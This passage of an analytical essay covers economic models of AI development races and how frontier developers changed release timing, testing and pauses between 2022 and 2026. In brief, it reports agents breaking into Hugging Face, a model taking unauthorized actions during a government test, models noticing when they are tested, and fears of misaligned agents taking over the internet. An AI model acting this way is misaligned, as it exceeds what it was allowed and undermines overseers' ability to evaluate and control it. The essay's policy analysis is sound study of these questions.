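Here $a_i$ is the best chance its technology could ever give it, and $b_i$ measures how hard the research is. Each team wants the highest chance of winning and keeps spending until it only just expects to break even. If a unit of investment costs $c_i$, as a fraction of the prize, the team stops when total investment reaches

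$$\rho_i=\frac{a_i}{c_i}-b_i$$

Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion, each unit of investment costs $10 billion, and $b$ is 2 for both teams. The strong team has an $a$ of 0.8 and the weak team 0.6, so their limits are 6 and 4 units. The strong team invests $60 billion and has a 60% chance of success. If the weak team then invested $10 billion, it would have a 6.7% chance of success, worth $6.7 billion. That is less than the investment, so it stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams racing to AGI will never be very large. In 2018 they counted about half a dozen serious contenders.

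This depends on the strong team being willing to spend its entire expected profit. If it maximizes profit instead, it invests less and the weak team enters. In the example, the strong team then spends $15 billion and the weak one $25 billion. The chance that anyone builds AGI drops from 60% to 45%, because together they spend less than the strong team would alone. (Naudé and Dimitri get this backwards at the end of their literature review, where they expect more competitors when the strongest team maximizes its chance of winning.) Both teams also enter if both maximize profit, spending about $19 billion and $9 billion. So the model gives a reason to expect few competitors only if the leader cares much more about winning than about money. That may be true of a state, or of a company whose founders think AGI will decide the future.

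Naudé and Dimitri also add a smaller prize for an AI that is advanced but not dominant. If this prize is worth $50 billion and gives the strong team up to a 20% chance of a partial success, the team increases its investment from $60 billion to $70 billion. Its chance of building AGI rises from 60% to 62%. (Their formula gives 70%, but that figure is the expected value of both prizes as a share of the full one.)

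They suggest that governments offer such a prize by buying AI systems with safety constraints built in. They expect the extra investment to produce a better AGI and discourage weak teams, though they accept that it also makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent. But in their model, spending more only raises a team's chance of success. It doesn't make the AGI safer, so any gain in safety would have to come from the conditions attached to the prize. A tax on unfriendly AGI would instead reduce investment. At 25%, it would cut the strong team's spending to $40 billion, and above 75% the team would give up.

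### The same resources split among more firms

New competitors may draw their researchers and chips from existing developers instead of adding to the industry's total resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore keep that total fixed and ask what happens when more firms share it. Each firm divides its portion between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

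A simple version of this trade-off shows how their main results can arise. Let $R$ be the industry's resources, $x_i$ what firm $i$ spends on speed and $X$ what all firms spend on speed together. AGI arrives at a rate of $X$ a year, firm $i$ is the winner with probability $x_i/X$, and the chance of a disaster is $X/R$, the share of all resources that goes to speed. The winner of a safe AGI gets $V$, and a disaster costs every firm $D$. At an interest rate $r$, the firm's expected payoff is

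$$\frac{x_i\left(1-\frac{X}{R}\right)V-X\,\frac{X}{R}\,D}{r+X}$$

The table sets $V$ and $D$ at 100, $R$ at 0.5 and the interest rate at 5%. If the industry spent everything on speed, AGI would arrive in two years on average.

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Expected value of AGI to each firm on arrival | Chance of disaster with twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 71 | 11.6% |
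| 2 | 26.4% | 10 | 25.9% |
| 3 | 32.2% | −10 | 32.7% |
| 5 | 37.4% | −25 | 38.5% |
| 10 | 41.5% | −36 | 43.1% |

A lone firm has no rival to take the prize from, so it hurries only because it would rather have AGI sooner. With two firms, each can gain at the other's expense by moving staff from safety to speed. Each also has less reason to prevent a disaster, because half the time the disaster would destroy a prize that the other firm would have won. With ten firms, the lost prize would usually have gone to another firm. So the more firms there are, the larger the share of the same pool of staff that works on speed.

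*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three pressures that this example combines: impatience, the danger that firms impose on one another, and the competition to be first.

With three or more firms, AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, and yet they race. In this version, the number of firms at which the value reaches zero is

$$n^*=1+\sqrt{1+\frac{V}{D}}$$

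or about 2.4 when winning is worth as much as a disaster costs. If winning were worth eight times as much, it would be 4. With three firms, each expects to lose 7.3 in today's money. If one of them put everything into safety while the others kept racing, it would expect to lose 14.6, because it would still face most of the danger and have no chance of the prize. If all three stopped, they would lose nothing.

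More resources bring AGI sooner whatever the number of firms, but they reduce the danger below this same critical number and increase it above. When there are fewer firms, they look forward to AGI, so impatience is one of their reasons to hurry. With twice the resources, AGI arrives soon anyway, and they can put a larger share of them into safety. When there are more firms, they dread AGI and would like to delay it. Extra resources make delay harder, so each firm concentrates on winning. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry of two firms less safe and an industry of ten safer, although in this example the effect is small compared with that of the number of firms.

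### Mergers, promises and a public competitor

The obvious remedy is to have fewer firms. In the example, merging ten into two would lower the chance of disaster from 42% to 26%. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that governments might combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and speed. The merger calculation leaves out what customers would pay in a market with two sellers and how much power the owner of the only AGI would have.

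A firm could also commit to developing more slowly and safely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this sometimes benefits the firm, because competitors slow down too. It does so only when a rival is rushing mainly for fear of that firm. In the two-firm example, if one firm cut its speed by about a quarter, the other would speed up by 5%. The chance of disaster would still fall from 26% to 24%, but the careful firm's expected profit would drop from 7.5 to 5.6.

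Rules that bind everyone avoid this problem. UChicago Harris reports that, for the same reason, executives who ask for regulation while spending billions on AI aren't necessarily insincere or public-spirited. A firm can want a limit that applies to its competitors too and still have good reason to race without one.

The remaining proposal is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. If such a project replaced one of the three firms in the example and did only safety work, the chance of disaster would drop from 32% to 26%, because only two firms would still be competing for the prize. A project that competed to win the prize for the nation would instead raise the chance of disaster.

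### The laggard that can still win

In the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap between leader and laggard always makes the race safer, because the leader is under less pressure and the laggard has no hope of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a laggard with some hope of winning can be more dangerous than an equally matched rival.

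Two states learn about a technology over time and can deploy it before they fully understand it. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and it has some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. A more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing reduces a state's utility by $e$, which is less than 1.

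Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1 and the leader winning counts as a loss of 0.5, the laggard's expected loss is 0.5 if it waits and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it deploys, so it deploys. If its chance of winning were only 5%, its expected loss from deploying would be 0.525, and it would wait. It would also wait if its chance of winning were still 30% but its enmity were 0.2, meaning that it considered losing a fifth as bad as a disaster. Its expected loss would then be 0.22 from deploying and 0.2 from waiting.

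A laggard that catches up no longer needs to risk deploying a system it doesn't understand. It can deploy one that is as powerful but that it now understands, with perhaps a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who cuts a corner. Runners who are level don't risk disqualification, and those far behind have given up, but someone slightly behind may see cheating as the only way to win. So a close race is safer than an unequal one if enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but the unequal race is safer if either condition fails.

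If the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it may itself deploy a riskier system to end the race first, much like the developer in Tan's model that enters because it thinks its own system is safer.

Safety research can increase the danger. In one numerical case, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Neither the leader nor the laggard then deploys anything while one is ahead of the other, and if they draw level they use the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, and only a much larger reduction would make up for the extra deployments. When enmity is high, states are more willing to deploy dangerous systems anyway, so making those systems safer is more likely to help.

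With three states, one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity or the laggards' capability is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. Stafford and colleagues suspect that more competitors would still raise the danger when rivals can easily learn each other's secrets, because a state that waits for a safe version is less likely to be first.

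Their results describe the best case, because when the game has several equilibria, they use the one with the lowest risk. They also assume that no state would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The safe top level gives everyone a reason to wait, though the main results largely hold without it.

### How much luck decides

The highest score always wins in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show how much this matters. They keep two states, the same trade-off and the same three kinds of information, but the first state's chance of winning is now

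$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}$$

where $k$ is a state's score and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of half a point, a state wins 62% of the time if $m$ is 1 and 95% of the time if $m$ is 6. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

Suppose both states know that they are equally capable. If one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 2.5 percentage points when $m$ is 1, and by about 15 points when $m$ is 6. Weighing this gain against the extra risk gives the safety level both would choose:

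$$\pi=\frac{2}{me}$$

with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, equal rivals take full precautions as long as $m$ is no higher than 2. At 6 their safety is one third, and at 20 it is one tenth.

Public information is dangerous because of these close races, so its danger shrinks quickly once luck plays a larger part, while the danger of private information comes from states that know they are weak and respond less to a little extra luck. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate, public information is more dangerous than private information only when $m$ is above 6. Below that, revealing large gaps reduces the danger more than revealing small ones increases it. A state that knows nothing, not even its own capability, is still at least as safe as one with private information.

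This means the warning against information applies in fewer cases than Armstrong and colleagues suggested, but the last stretch before AGI may be one of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily to get one sooner, and went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

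Their other historical cases suggest that better information about rivals can either slow a race or start one. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built its own in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had 4 to its own 40. With better information, the Americans would have known that they could take their time. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 started a close race in space, while South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the late 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are poor evidence of how often each occurs, since each case has other explanations and none includes a measure of how much safety work was skipped.

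Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer. In the no-information case with enmity at 1, making the loser's safety count as much as the winner's halves the safety level that both states choose, unless they had more than enough incentive to be fully cautious. AGI may well be like this, because a follower that has lost the race can still release a dangerous system.

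### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race when they can see each other's earlier choices, progress and accumulated risk. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed data from 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps.

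Each round also paid a few points:

| This participant's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied participants split the prize. But a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

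Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, and registered in advance, that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. Nor did a separate test of participants' appetite for risk predict their choices. (They added the 10% group later.)

The higher risk may have made so little difference because both groups had nearly the same incentive to play Unsafe once. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that round carries a 10% chance of a setback if the maximum risk is 90%, and a 6.7% chance if the maximum is 60%. The expected payoff is about 99 points in the first case and 103 in the second, compared with 59 for staying level with the rival.

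In unplanned analyses of 2,888 choices from the second round onward, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate reverses slightly, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether falling behind makes people reckless, as it does in the model by Stafford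 and colleagues.

It also gives little evidence about how large rivalry's effect is, because every participant had a rival, whereas the students in the earlier preemption experiment also played alone. A setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, and only if that participant won or tied, so nobody had to fear a disaster caused by the other side. The results do support the claim that unsafe conduct spreads when competitors can see it, even among people with no particular taste for risk.

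### A rival's strength and a rival's conduct

More information makes a race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that firms that can watch each other closely are mostly better able to stop. The results differ because the models involve different kinds of information. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how capable a rival is, but they choose their safety levels once, at the same time, so they can't see or respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see whether a rival has stopped or slowed down, and then do the same.

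The difference shows up even if two teams know exactly how far apart they are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 0.5, sets its safety at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It expects a payoff of 0.4, and the laggard, which values the leader's success half as much as its own, expects 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the laggard. But the laggard could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8.

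Now suppose the leader would notice the cut and could respond before either team finished. The race would return to a safety level of 0.4, and the laggard would end up with 0.2 instead of the 0.5 it had. The laggard therefore does better to keep its precautions in place. Both teams knew the size of the gap all along, so the outcome changed because the leader could see the laggard's precautions and react in time.

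This wouldn't work at an enmity of 1, where the laggard thinks losing is as bad as a disaster and so has nothing to protect. It would also fail if the laggard could cut its safety too late for the leader to respond.

An AI developer can learn about a rival's capability from a benchmark score, and about its conduct from proof that it has halted a training run or kept its safety staff. Verifying conduct without exposing capability is hard, since an inspector who confirms that a run has stopped also learns how far it got. An inspector trusted by both sides could keep that information private and report only whether the run had stopped. Regular capability scores can also reveal conduct. A single score shows a developer how close its rival is, which may be a reason to hurry, but monthly scores also show whether the rival has slowed down.

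## What AI developers have done when rivals were close

In November 2022, OpenAI entered the chatbot market ahead of a rival that had decided to wait. Anthropic had finished training the first version of Claude that summer but held it back, partly to test it further and partly because it feared starting a race, *Time* reported in 2024. That autumn, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) reports that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. Staff added a chat window to a model they already had, and the company released ChatGPT on 30 November.

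If that account is right, OpenAI rushed to beat a launch that Anthropic wasn't planning. Tan's developers can make the same mistake, because they see how close a rival is to release but not what it intends. But OpenAI might have launched ChatGPT that winter without any rumour. It already favoured early release, and its leaders expected so little of ChatGPT that they called it a low-key research preview.

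Google's response is better documented. It had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, largely in-house. Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared an emergency. A month later, the New York Times described a company presentation that proposed to "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept when releasing AI and to speed up internal reviews. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

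This looks like a rival lowering an entry threshold, since Google became more willing to take risks in those weeks while its technology barely changed. But Google also learned from ChatGPT that people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. That made entry more attractive for any company, and would have done so even if OpenAI had shut ChatGPT down the next day.

### Shorter tests and another code red

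When DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Executives rarely state the preemption argument so plainly. But AI shares had fallen sharply that day, so he may have meant the promise of new products for investors as much as for DeepSeek.

In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for checks that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week for o3. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the work blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

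Both explanations may be true. Automation speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, but it helps less with finding faults that nobody has thought of, and faults of that kind took two months to find in GPT-4. OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, each a smaller step from the last, so even a company without rivals might have spent less time testing each one.

Developers still took some precautions in 2025 despite competition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies stayed in the market and paid for the safeguards. Qi's model can't represent this choice, because in it a developer can make a system safer only by releasing it later. The report also found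 that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often notice when they are being tested. This makes losing testing time more harmful.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Two weeks later, Altman told OpenAI's staff to treat improving ChatGPT as a "code red", the Wall Street Journal reported in *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' as Google Threatens AI Lead* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, said that the code red had helped, but that the model had been in development for a long time and the code red wasn't why it was coming out that week.

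In the same memo, OpenAI postponed other products, including advertising and shopping agents, to free people to work on ChatGPT. Competition from a close rival therefore sped up some of its work and delayed the rest. Models in which each developer has a single product leave this out, and would mislead anyone who counted the postponed products as a sign of restraint.

### Promises that depend on rivals

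OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before the company releases it. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

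Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a similar exception from 2024. If a rival went ahead without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because, as in Tan's cancellation, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

How much a second release increases the risk depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model with weak safeguards, so a second adds little. But with loss of control, each system can go wrong separately. If the rival's system and the second system each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing both raises the total from 10% to 19%. The exception is therefore reasonable for misuse but much harder to justify for loss of control.

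A conditional promise can also discourage a rival from cutting corners. In the repeated version of RAND's game, each country held back as long as the other did. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets the company lower its requirements when a rival is careless but doesn't commit it to raise them when a rival is careful. OpenAI's 2018 Charter went much further, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first.

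In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, not to train stronger models without adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in its new policy that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it would still delay development if it both led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

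That last condition resembles an equilibrium in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind always races, while the leader may stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up.

Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition for dropping the promise. It said that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, and that governments had not followed with rules of their own. Because the promise had become awkward to interpret and burdensome to keep, Anthropic might have dropped it even if its rivals had been further behind.

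### Willing to stop if the others stop

A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and take it as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

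Hassabis's answer fits a coordination game, where trust is enough to get everyone to stop. Amodei said only which outcome he would like best, and his answer also fits a prisoner's dilemma, where a player would like everyone to stop but would need an enforceable agreement. Neither man risked anything by answering this way, since nobody expected all the competitors to pause.

By summer the statements had become more formal. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. In it they describe every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation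 of AI research, and ask the US government to support the tools for slowing it together. They see the decisions being made, so their view of what drives those decisions deserves some weight, but a petition for government help with coordination naturally emphasizes competition.

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test.

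Anthropic was the second to announce a pause, so it may have stopped because OpenAI had, but its own incidents would explain the pause just as well. Anthropic disclosed its pause only after it had ended, so the pause couldn't have reassured OpenAI while it lasted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

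### The September call

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. Although the incident was OpenAI's, he wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

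In Choi and colleagues' model, firms also learn from each other's failures, but only after a release. Here the evidence came from an internal test, so other developers learned from it without anyone entering the market.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thought current models provide plenty of evidence, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, he was saying that the hazard had risen and that safety research had become more productive. Both changes favour pacing in the paper's model, even if competition stays as fierce.

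Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support for Anthropic's call. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A leader has an obvious interest in a slower race, provided everyone slows down. That would explain Anthropic's call but not the support from companies that were behind, though voicing support commits a company to very little.

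### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was taking several steps without waiting for its rivals. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, and had temporarily restricted its own staff's use of one model, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). For 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, a rule it calls an experiment.

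| Step | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | The main training run of the next model | Smaller experiments, and research with existing models |
| General releases paused | Sales of new frontier models to the public | Use of those models inside Anthropic |
| Full internal deployment of one model delayed | Most staff use of that model | Testing it, and work with other models |
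| 14-day wait | Capabilities research with the newest model | The same research with older models |

No rival had just launched anything that would explain these steps, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" among American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. The passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* adds that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that feared losing everything if a rival reached AGI first would be unlikely to give up six weeks when its rivals were this close.

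It gave up much less than six weeks of progress, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and found a median effect of dangerous capabilities arriving only 2 to 3 days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates this effect.

A six-week delay to the training run can set Anthropic back by only two or three days. Research continues while the run waits, so the company loses only the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster. Having it 42 days late then sets the company back by 42 × 0.06/1.06, or about 2.4 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set the company back three weeks. This simple calculation ignores that a run starting in January can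 use methods discovered since November, which makes the loss smaller still.

Amodei and the forecasters are therefore measuring different things. If Anthropic leads by three months, releasing a product six weeks late uses up nearly half of its lead in the market, while a setback of two or three days uses up about 3% of its lead in research. The delay may well hurt the business and still hardly change when anyone reaches AGI.

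The 14-day wait could have a larger effect, though it sounds like the smaller concession, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept to it until AI had taken over AI research, it would delay that point by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. They say the effect is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near a cliff slowing from 90 km/h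 to 85.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This resembles the choice in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where each firm divides its people between speed and safety. The reassignment may matter more than the training delay because it lasts longer. We can't tell how far the balance has shifted without knowing how many people still build models.

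Anthropic could have had several reasons besides safety to delay training that month. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), its shares had begun trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81 billion. A company with that much new money can more easily wait for income from its next model. Safety researchers had been publicly criticizing Anthropic, and protesters had gathered at its headquarters the day its shares began trading. A new majority in Congress had promised to regulate AI. The share price didn't fall in response to the delay either. It rose about 7% when the market opened, but the rise is hard to interpret because unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend.

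### Late release and fast research

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it for another seven months. The model could help OpenAI's staff with some programming but couldn't do much research, so it went mostly unused until customers got it. At the time, a developer that delayed a release earned nothing from its newest system during the delay.

In late 2026, a developer can use a new model immediately, without releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but outsiders can see some of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis,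 which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also unreleased.

So a developer now decides separately when to use a model and when to release it. It can delay a release for half a year without slowing its research, and in the earlier example a developer that did so doubled its lead. The delay may even speed up research, if the release would have taken computing power away from it.

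If the main prize goes to whoever builds the strongest system, rivals can race at full speed in private while both hold back from the market. A long wait before the first release would normally count against the preemption models, which predict when the first developer enters, but in this case it doesn't show that the race has slowed. Anthropic's pause on general releases is compatible with a private race. Its training delay and 14-day wait are better evidence of deliberate slowing, because they restrict the research itself.

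It also makes restraint harder for rivals to see. Anthropic has let outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company with employee-like access, the kind of disclosure that *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* favours. Amodei called this the key step for making a pacing commitment verifiable. That access will reassure competitors only if the evaluators can report whether Anthropic is keeping to the pace.

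### Which predictions fit

AI developers' behavior from 2022 to 2025 mostly fits the view that a rival makes a developer enter the market sooner. Google lowered its bar for release within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and Altman said OpenAI would bring releases forward because of DeepSeek. OpenAI's code red also fits, provided the view allows for customers switching to a better product. OpenAI had entered the market three years before Google's advance and had far more users, yet it reacted as though it could lose them. In Qi's model, a leader keeps its share whatever its rival releases later, so OpenAI would have had no reason for alarm.

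The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that danger can't slow a race. In November, American developers were still only months apart, much as they had been during the code red a year earlier. But the evidence of danger had changed, and after the summer's incidents two of the closest rivals paused some of their training. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* would lead us to expect such pauses as the hazard rises, and Hassabis's answer at Davos is also consistent with both papers.

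Tan can fairly reply that the pauses were short and set the companies back little. OpenAI lost two weeks of training and Anthropic lost two to three days of progress, which is too little to hand a rival the lead. A company that accepts a six-week delay now might also behave differently once it has a finished AGI. Anthropic still rejects a full stop, partly because it doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

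Developers have so far shown little sign of waiting for each other to enter first. Anthropic came closest in 2022, when it held Claude back, but its stated reason was fear of starting a race rather than hope of learning from OpenAI's mistakes. It released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of competition

The effect of rivalry cannot be measured, because there is no case of the same developer with the same system but no rival. Every leading developer has had close competitors since 2023, and earlier years differ in too many other ways to provide a comparison.

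A release soon after a rival's is weak evidence of a reaction, because companies now release so many models that this often happens by chance. Suppose three rivals each release six notable models a year, on random dates. If a fourth developer ignored them completely, each of its releases would still have a 68% chance of coming within 23 days after one of theirs, the gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Shared causes also produce releases close together. When new chips arrive or a new training method spreads, several companies have better models ready at about the same time, and they look as if they were reacting to each other.

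The cases that become public aren't a fair sample either. Reporters are more likely to hear about a test that an employee thinks was rushed than about one that took as long as planned. Companies announce delays they want credit for and can keep quiet about those caused by technical failures. Executives' explanations can't settle whether competition forced a decision, because saying it did excuses the decision and saying it didn't protects the company's reputation.

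The ten or so episodes also can't be treated as separate tests, because they come from a handful of companies that watch each other and hire each other's staff. Nearly all the 2026 episodes came after the same break-in. The rise in danger, the share sales and the prospect of regulation arrived within months of one another, so any of them could explain why developers slowed down.

The companies' own planning records would be much more informative. If a team moved a model's planned release from March to February within a week after a rival's surprise launch, and its test results hadn't changed, competition would be the most likely reason. A few dozen such records, including those where the date didn't move, would give a better estimate of the size of the effect than all the public statements made since 2022.

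## Rules that would change when developers enter

A rule delays entry if it makes leading less attractive compared with following or forbids early entry. Raising the fear of a catastrophe does neither in Tan's basic model, because both developers suffer the same loss whoever goes first. The two remedies in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore change what the leader pays and what the follower receives, which don't cancel out when a developer compares leading with following.

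### Making the leader pay

Suppose a government charges the leader a liability $P$ if its system proves unsafe. The follower pays nothing, so $P$ stays in the comparison and the entry threshold becomes

$$V=\frac{I+(1-\pi)P}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

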